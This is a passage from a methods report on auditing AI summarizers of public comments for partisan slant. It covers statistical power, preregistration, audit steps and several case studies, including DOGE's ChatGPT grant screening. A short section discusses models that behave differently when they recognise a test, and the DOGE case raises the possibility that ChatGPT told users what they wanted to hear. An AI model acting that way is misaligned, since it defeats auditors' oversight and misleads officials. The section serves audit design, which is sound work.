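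The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent, but the study needs about 2.7 times as many documents, or about 770 instead of 283 in the matched-pair example. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/320, the next with 0.05/319 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

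The correction has to cover every test that could have produced the reported result. Kim and colleagues had four measures for each of four hypotheses about identity. They took the smallest of the four *p*-values for each hypothesis and corrected for the number of hypotheses with Holm's method, but at that step they did not correct for having picked the smallest. When there is no effect, the smallest of four independent *p*-values falls below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time. The flaw does not change which hypotheses passed. The smallest *p*-value for race was 0.00065, which is still only about 0.01 when multiplied by 16, the total number of tests, and the smallest for the job was far lower.

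Having fewer tests is better than correcting for many. An agency can name one main test, such as the difference between the sides in coverage of required arguments, and treat the rest as leads for a later study. Preregistration means recording such decisions with a date before seeing the results. For a study of slant, the record should cover:

- the sides, the neutral baseline and the list of required points
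- the main measure and the test
- the smallest slant that matters, and the numbers of documents and runs
- the treatment of form letters, failed runs and disputed labels
- when data collection will stop

The last item matters because a researcher who tests after each batch and stops at the first significant result gets more false alarms. With five equal batches, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

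A preregistered study can still depart from its plan, but readers can see where it did. Kim and colleagues had registered a higher reading level as the less desirable outcome. When the street vendors' summaries had a lower one, they reclassified both directions as context-dependent. They disclose this change in the paper, along with two others: they kept comments from organizations, which they had planned to exclude, and replaced a model that its developer had retired. None of these changes affected the statistical tests for reading level, which covered differences in either direction. But without the registration, a reader could not have known that the interpretation came after the result.

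### Showing that slant is small

A non-significant result may mean that a system has no slant or that the study was too small to detect it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in AI-assisted student writing, had about 20 essays per gender, enough to detect only gaps of at least 0.875 standard deviations. With a neutral AI assistant, the gap was 0.22 and not significant. The paper attributes this to low power "rather than absent bias", but a study this small can't show which explanation is correct. Detecting a gap of 0.22 reliably would take about 325 essays per gender.

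The housing study reports its limits more carefully. With 150 matched scenarios and three runs of each version, it found no effect of identity on rent, and its confidence intervals extended about $350 a month either way. The paper states that the study would very likely have found an effect larger than that, but might well have missed one of $50. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, narrowing the intervals to $50 either way would take 49 times as many scenarios, or 7,350.

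An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that any slant is small. The researcher first sets a limit, such as 5 percentage points in either direction. The test then has to reject two possibilities, that the slant is at least 5 points in favour of one side and that it is at least 5 points in favour of the other. With each at the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. If the true slant is zero, 80 per cent power takes about:

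*n* = 8.6 × (*s*/limit)²

With *s* = 0.30 and a limit of 0.05, the study needs about 310 documents. If the true slant is 0.025, still within the limit, it needs about 890 because the result is more likely to fall outside the limit. Showing that signed errors split somewhere between 45-55 and 55-45 takes about 860 independent errors when the true split is even. At a 20 per cent error rate, that requires 4,300 summaries.

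The slants a study can rule out depend on its observed interval, not its minimum detectable effect. A study planned to detect 5 points might produce an estimate of 3 points with an interval from −1 to 7. That result is not significant, but the interval still includes 5. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, therefore lists the effects its design could detect, then uses the observed intervals and equivalence limits set in advance to show which effects the data exclude.

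Choosing the limit requires a judgement about harm that statistics can't provide. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) set out to detect a 25 per cent fall in a model's persuasiveness, and states, "We have no scientific justification for this number." An agency can start by considering what officials would miss. In a docket with 500 supporting comments, a slant of 5 percentage points in coverage of main arguments leaves out the arguments of 25 more supporters than equal treatment would. The agency may lose little if those 25 repeat arguments that appear in other summaries, but even a 1-point slant may be too much if each makes a different legal objection.

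Large studies can find slants that are too small to matter. In the Kim study, summaries of street vendors' comments were shorter by 0.3 per cent of the comment's length, or about one word for a 300-word comment. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), but the study's Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect by about six to one. Small studies can also miss a slant that would mislead officials, so a report should give the size of the slant and its interval along with the *p*-value.

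### When one docket is too small

Most rulemaking dockets have too few comments for any of these tests. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, the main US site for comments, an average of about 317 per docket. But a few huge dockets account for much of the total. FiscalNote's *How Regulatory Comments Have Changed From Obama to Trump*, which covers six years under both presidents, reports an average of 253 comments per docket under Obama and 2,605 under Trump, but a median of 3 under both. A chart in *D Supplementary Figures* shows that in every year from 2005 to 2020, most proposed rules on the site received fewer than ten comments.

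Comments to the Federal Communications Commission, which has its own comment system, follow a similar pattern. According to TV Technology's *Comments on FCC License Renewals for ABC Stations Top 150,000*, the commission's busiest docket received 100,801 comments in the 30 days before 29 July 2026, and its third busiest received 385.

If 20 per cent of summaries contain one signed error, and both sides offer equal opportunities for error, these are the slants that a check of every summary could detect:

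| Comments in the docket | Expected signed errors | True split detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | None |
| 55 | 11 | 92 to 8 |
| 385 | 77 | 66 to 34 |
| 970 | 194 | 60 to 40 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 47 |

A split must include at least six signed errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side 6 per cent of the time. At this error rate, finding six errors requires about 30 comments.

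The number of comments is a poor guide to a docket's importance. Mondaq's *Antitrust HSR Update* (2026) describes a federal request for information on the form that companies file before large mergers. The request drew only 55 comments, but they came from state enforcers, industry groups and the lawyers who complete the forms. If the summaries contained 11 signed errors, only a split of 10 to 1 or worse would be significant. With so few comments, having someone read them all and correct the summaries is more useful to an agency than a statistical test, which is for judging how a system will treat other documents.

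In large dockets, a sample is enough, and the number of summaries needed hardly depends on the size of the docket. Detecting a 60-40 split takes about 970 summaries whether there are 20,000 comments or 2 million. But the researcher should count the comments available to download, because the totals displayed on Regulations.gov were unreliable until recently. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that a commenter who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. The press reported 500,000 comments on the grants proposal, when the true count was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question about how many people a commenter represents from the form in September 2026.

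To test a system that mostly handles small dockets, an agency has to pool them. About 18 dockets of 55 comments would provide the 970 summaries. As with short and long comments, the agency should compare the two sides within each docket and then average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

Comments are also clustered by docket. If the slant varies between dockets with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study of 20 dockets can't reliably detect an average slant below about 6 points, however many comments each docket contains. Adding dockets helps more than adding comments from the same dockets.

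Pooling dockets also requires sides that represent the same interests in each one. Suppose a summarizer favours regulated companies. When an agency proposes a stricter rule, most companies oppose it, so the errors help opponents. When the agency proposes to repeal a rule, most companies support the repeal, so the errors help supporters. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of docket, pooling errors by support and opposition could give an even split, while pooling them by companies and their critics would reveal the slant.

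## Auditing a summarizer that an agency or legislature already uses

An agency that already uses a summarizer can test it using the real prompt and documents and the summaries that officials read. Suppose a state water agency has used one for a year on comments in 40 dockets, and an association of utilities complains that it leaves out the utilities' arguments. The steps below would show whether the association is right. A legislature could use the same steps for bill summaries, treating the political parties as the sides.

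### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the question, the sides and the tolerable slant. The question here could be whether summaries omit the main argument more often for utilities than for residents. These sides represent the same interests in every docket, unlike supporters and opponents. The agency might decide to tolerate a gap of up to 5 percentage points.

2. Obtain the prompt, the exact model version and its settings, and a list of every processing step. Software may remove duplicates, translate comments or cut off long ones before the model receives them, and staff may edit the results. A limit of ten pages per comment would hurt the side that writes long comments, whichever model the agency used.

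3. Publish the analysis plan before anyone reads a summary. The test documents should stay private until the end, so that nobody can adjust the system to them.

4. Draw a random sample of past summaries from the system's logs, not from the summaries that officials kept or that someone complained about. If 10 per cent of summaries omit the main argument, about 620 from each side are enough to detect a gap of 5 points, or to show that an even-handed system's gap is smaller. This assumes independent errors, so the sample should cover as many dockets as possible.

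5. Run matched pairs through a copy of the whole system. The two versions of a comment must go in separate batches, because software that removes duplicates could discard one of them.

6. Have judges from both sides rate the summaries blind, using a list of required points.

7. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt or the processing. Running the old and new systems on the same documents gives the most precise comparison. An agency that tests 12 updates at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so it should confirm an alarm on fresh documents before acting on it.

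The agency should keep both the model's raw output and the edited text that officials receive. If the gap between the sides is 8 points in the raw summaries and 3 points after editing, staff edits removed most of it. If the gap grows from 0 to 6 points, the editing caused it.

Past summaries and matched pairs can give different results. If utilities' arguments are missing more often from past summaries but the pairs show no difference, the cause is probably something like length, and raising the page limit may help. If the pairs show a slant but the past summaries look even, some other error may be hiding the slant, and fixing that error could expose it.

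### What an outsider can check

An outsider with only the published summaries can compare them with the public comments, record the signed errors and check which of each side's arguments the summaries include. Marcum and Paine use Spicy Regs and Mirrulations, two free collections of comments from Regulations.gov. With these, a researcher doesn't have to download the comments through the site.

This comparison can show that a set of summaries favours one side, but not whether the model, the prompt or an editor is responsible, or how much the summaries would vary on another run. Putting the same comments through a public chatbot doesn't answer these questions either, because the agency's model version, prompt and processing may all be different.

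The outsider may also lack some of the sources. Agencies do not publish every comment in full, so an apparent hallucination could come from an unpublished passage. Marcum and Paine count 129 agencies that do not take part in Regulations.gov, and some of them, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, run their own comment systems.

If the agency has published a single summary of the whole docket, as Canada did for each topic of its AI consultation, the outsider has only a few sentences to examine. The outsider may find a serious omission in them, but would need many summaries to establish a consistent tendency. The best next step is a freedom of information request for the prompt, the model version and the raw output.

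### The Consult evaluation in Scotland

The British government's Incubator for AI tested its tool, Consult, on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and published an unusually detailed evaluation (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Four experts from the Scottish Government revised the lists over several rounds. Six reviewers then split the responses between them, saw Consult's themes already ticked on each one, and changed any that seemed wrong.

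The main result was an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines precision, here the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer settles on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The reported score is the average over all responses with at least one theme. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier evaluation on a different topic, comparing two human reviewers' themes with each other gave an F1 score of 0.81.

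Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than the exact counts. Across the six questions, themes moved by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, although two questions each had a theme that moved five places. But even a move of one place can matter. On the second question, the corrections reversed the order of the two most common themes:

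| | Theme A | Theme B |
|---|---|---|
| Consult's count | 318 | 277 |
| Added by reviewers | 16 | 70 |
| Removed by reviewers | 84 | 18 |
| Reviewers' count | 250 | 329 |
| Expected count if reviewers had corrected only a random fifth of responses | 304 | 287 |

A led by 41 responses in Consult's counts, but B led by 79 in the reviewers' counts. The last row matters because the reviewers said they would prefer not to check every response in future. If they had checked only a fifth of the responses, A would probably have stayed in first place.

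The evaluation doesn't show whether the disagreements favoured one side, because it identifies these themes only by letter and doesn't break down the corrections by respondents' views on regulation. Consult overstated the case for regulation if A was an argument for stricter rules and B an argument against them, and understated it if the reverse was true.

The label "Other", for reasons that no theme covered, is a good place to look for slant. Reviewers used it 793 times and Consult only 47 times. Reviewers said they used it partly because they needed somewhere to put negative responses. In about a third of the cases where they added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded a respondent as giving no reason when the reviewer found one. If that happened mostly to critics of the proposals, Consult made their responses look less reasoned than they were.

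The reviewers also saw the AI's answer first, so their judgments were not independent of it. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, and only one person checked each. The F1 score is therefore probably higher than it would have been if the reviewers had started from a blank form. An agency could measure this effect by hiding the AI's themes for a random half of the responses.

The agency or legislature could also test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the data. Suppose it replaces a correct theme with a wrong one in 100 responses from each side, and the reviewers catch 80 of the errors that hurt supporters but only 50 of those that hurt opponents. Human review would then introduce a slant against opponents, even if the AI's errors were evenly divided between the two sides.

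### Slant from the operator's prompt

An agency's prompt can slant the output of a model that has no lean of its own. For example, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) screened humanities grants with ChatGPT, though this involved classification and not summaries. Staff of the endowment had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then used ChatGPT on grants that they had marked "N/A", to look for more that DOGE could terminate.

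Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and "at all" invited a yes for even a remote connection. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that mentioned only the industry and ended in "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient texts attributed to Moses, because they could shed light on Jewish thought.

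Rechecking only the grants marked "N/A" also made the process one-sided. If ChatGPT had wrongly answered yes for 10 per cent of 1,000 such grants, it would have added 100 grants to the list. The recheck could not have removed any grant that staff had wrongly rated as DEI. An agency would create the same problem if it used AI to recheck only the comments it had classified as supportive.

DOGE combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and terminated more than 1,400 grants. The endowment's acting chairman testified that he did not know ChatGPT had produced some of the reasons. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have given users the answers it inferred they wanted. That is plausible, but to test it, an auditor would have to run the same descriptions with other prompts, for example by defining DEI and asking whether promoting it was a project's main purpose.

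According to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, the government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon rejected this, holding that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (quoted in Ascher, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, 2026), since DOGE had chosen the tool, the prompt and the criterion. She found that the grant terminations violated the guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing them.

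A prompt can also slant summaries in less obvious ways. Suppose the water agency's prompt is "Summarize the practical problems that this comment raises." The summary of the utility manager's comment on lead testing would probably leave out her support for the rule and her best evidence. A summary of an opponent's comment about costs would leave out much less. Whoever wrote the prompt may only have wanted to help engineers plan.

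To measure the prompt's effect, the agency can run the same comments with a second prompt, such as "State the commenter's position and every reason given for it." Suppose the summarizer omits the main argument from 30 per cent of supporters' comments and 12 per cent of opponents' with the agency's prompt, but from 11 and 10 per cent with the second prompt. Changing the prompt then reduces the gap from 18 percentage points to 1. If the gap stayed near 18 points with several reasonable prompts, the agency would have to look for the cause in the model, the processing or the comments.

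### Slant confined to a few topics

A summarizer may slant its summaries on only a few subjects, and averaging over all subjects hides this. If the slant affects 2 per cent of documents, the average effect is one fiftieth of the effect in those documents. Because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size, detecting the slant across all documents takes a sample 2,500 times as large as detecting it in the affected documents alone.

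Suppose the summaries of one topic omit 10 percentage points more of one side's required points, and no other topic is affected. If the differences between matched summaries have a standard deviation of 30 points, these are the numbers of matched pairs needed for 80 per cent power:

| Method | Matched pairs |
|---|---|
| Test only the affected topic | 71 |
| Test ten likely topics separately, with a Bonferroni correction | 1,200 |
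| Sample all documents at random, then analyze the affected topic separately | 3,550 |
| Sample all documents at random and average the results | About 177,000 |

An agency therefore has to choose topics where slant is likely and sample each separately. Good candidates are topics on which the parties disagree sharply, topics that have drawn complaints, and proposals that affect the agency's own powers or budget. A random sample of everything else is still useful because the next audit can examine any unexpected topic where errors cluster. When the agency reports an overall figure, it should weight each topic by its share of the real documents.

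Rules on AI belong on the list because the company that built the summarizer may gain or lose from them. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy had this conflict of interest, since AI companies' models helped summarize it. Mahajan's audit didn't cover a consultation on any other technology, so it can't show whether the models favoured AI or would soften criticism of any industry. To find out, the agency could take comments that criticize AI and make matched versions about another technology, keeping only arguments that make sense for both.

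Testing whether a model favours its own developer requires at least two models. In this invented example, each comment makes the same criticism of either company A or company B, and the table gives the share of critical points that each company's model includes:

| | Comment criticizes A | Comment criticizes B |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 60% | 72% |
| B's model | 68% | 70% |

A's model includes 12 points less of the criticism when it concerns A than when it concerns B. B's model also includes less when it concerns A, by 2 points, perhaps because the criticism fits A less naturally. The 10-point difference between the models could reflect favouritism by A's model, B's model or both. Testing a third model, from a company that competes with neither, could help distinguish these possibilities.

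Choosing a neutral AI judge is also harder here. A judge from another developer may have no reason to favour company A, but that developer still has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Human reviewers should therefore judge these summaries.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test, so a good result on matched pairs may not hold in everyday use. Fictional legislators, implausibly tidy comments or a long series of near-identical texts could each reveal that it is a test. The agency should use real comments with as few edits as possible, send them in ordinary batches and keep words such as "audit" out of file names and instructions.

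Two checks can reveal a difference between testing and normal use. First, auditors can run past comments through the test copy, using the same model version, and compare the new summaries with those in the logs. If omissions differ by more than run-to-run variation explains, the copy doesn't reproduce normal use. Second, they can mix edited comments with real ones and ask people, or another model, to pick out the edited ones. If the guesses are no better than chance, the edits are probably hard to detect. Neither check is conclusive, because the summarizer could respond to a clue that the people or the other model missed. This is another reason to include past summaries in the audit, since the system produced them before anyone planned it.

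### US procurement rules and the 2026 inquiry

US federal agencies already must address political neutrality when they buy a language model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets out two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated in guidance in May that agencies must enforce both principles in their purchases.

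The memorandum requires contracts for new models to address the principles. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report problems. They may also ask for system prompts and bias test results, including results from tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, but the memorandum doesn't require this. It sets no limit on the size of a slant. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

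These rules leave two gaps that matter for summaries. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user's prompt requests them or the user can readily see them. A developer could therefore comply even if its model had an unintended slant, or if an agency used it with a prompt like DOGE's. User reports are also a poor way to find omissions, because an official who reads only the summary can't see what is missing. An agency could close part of the first gap by requiring vendors to help audit the summarizer on the agency's own documents.

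The main new security requirements for federal AI contracts, in the General Services Administration's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), were still a proposal in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the clause met substantial resistance from industry and that the agency published a heavily revised version in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the revision would impose substantial duties on contractors that process government data with language models. Such safeguards can protect a commenter's personal details, but they don't prevent a summarizer from omitting the commenter's main argument.

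The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, is studying how agencies handle comments, and it sought consultants for the project in April, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October 2026, ACUS asked people who had commented on proposed rules for their views on how agencies receive, publish and respond to comments, with a deadline of 28 December. It also plans to examine the tools that agencies use. The notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but not artificial intelligence specifically, according to the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input on the Federal Rulemaking Comment Process*. Commenters could still ask ACUS to recommend that agencies publish their prompts, model versions and raw summaries, which would let outsiders carry out most of the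 audit. ACUS recommendations are not binding, but agencies are expected to adopt them promptly, according to the National Law Review article.
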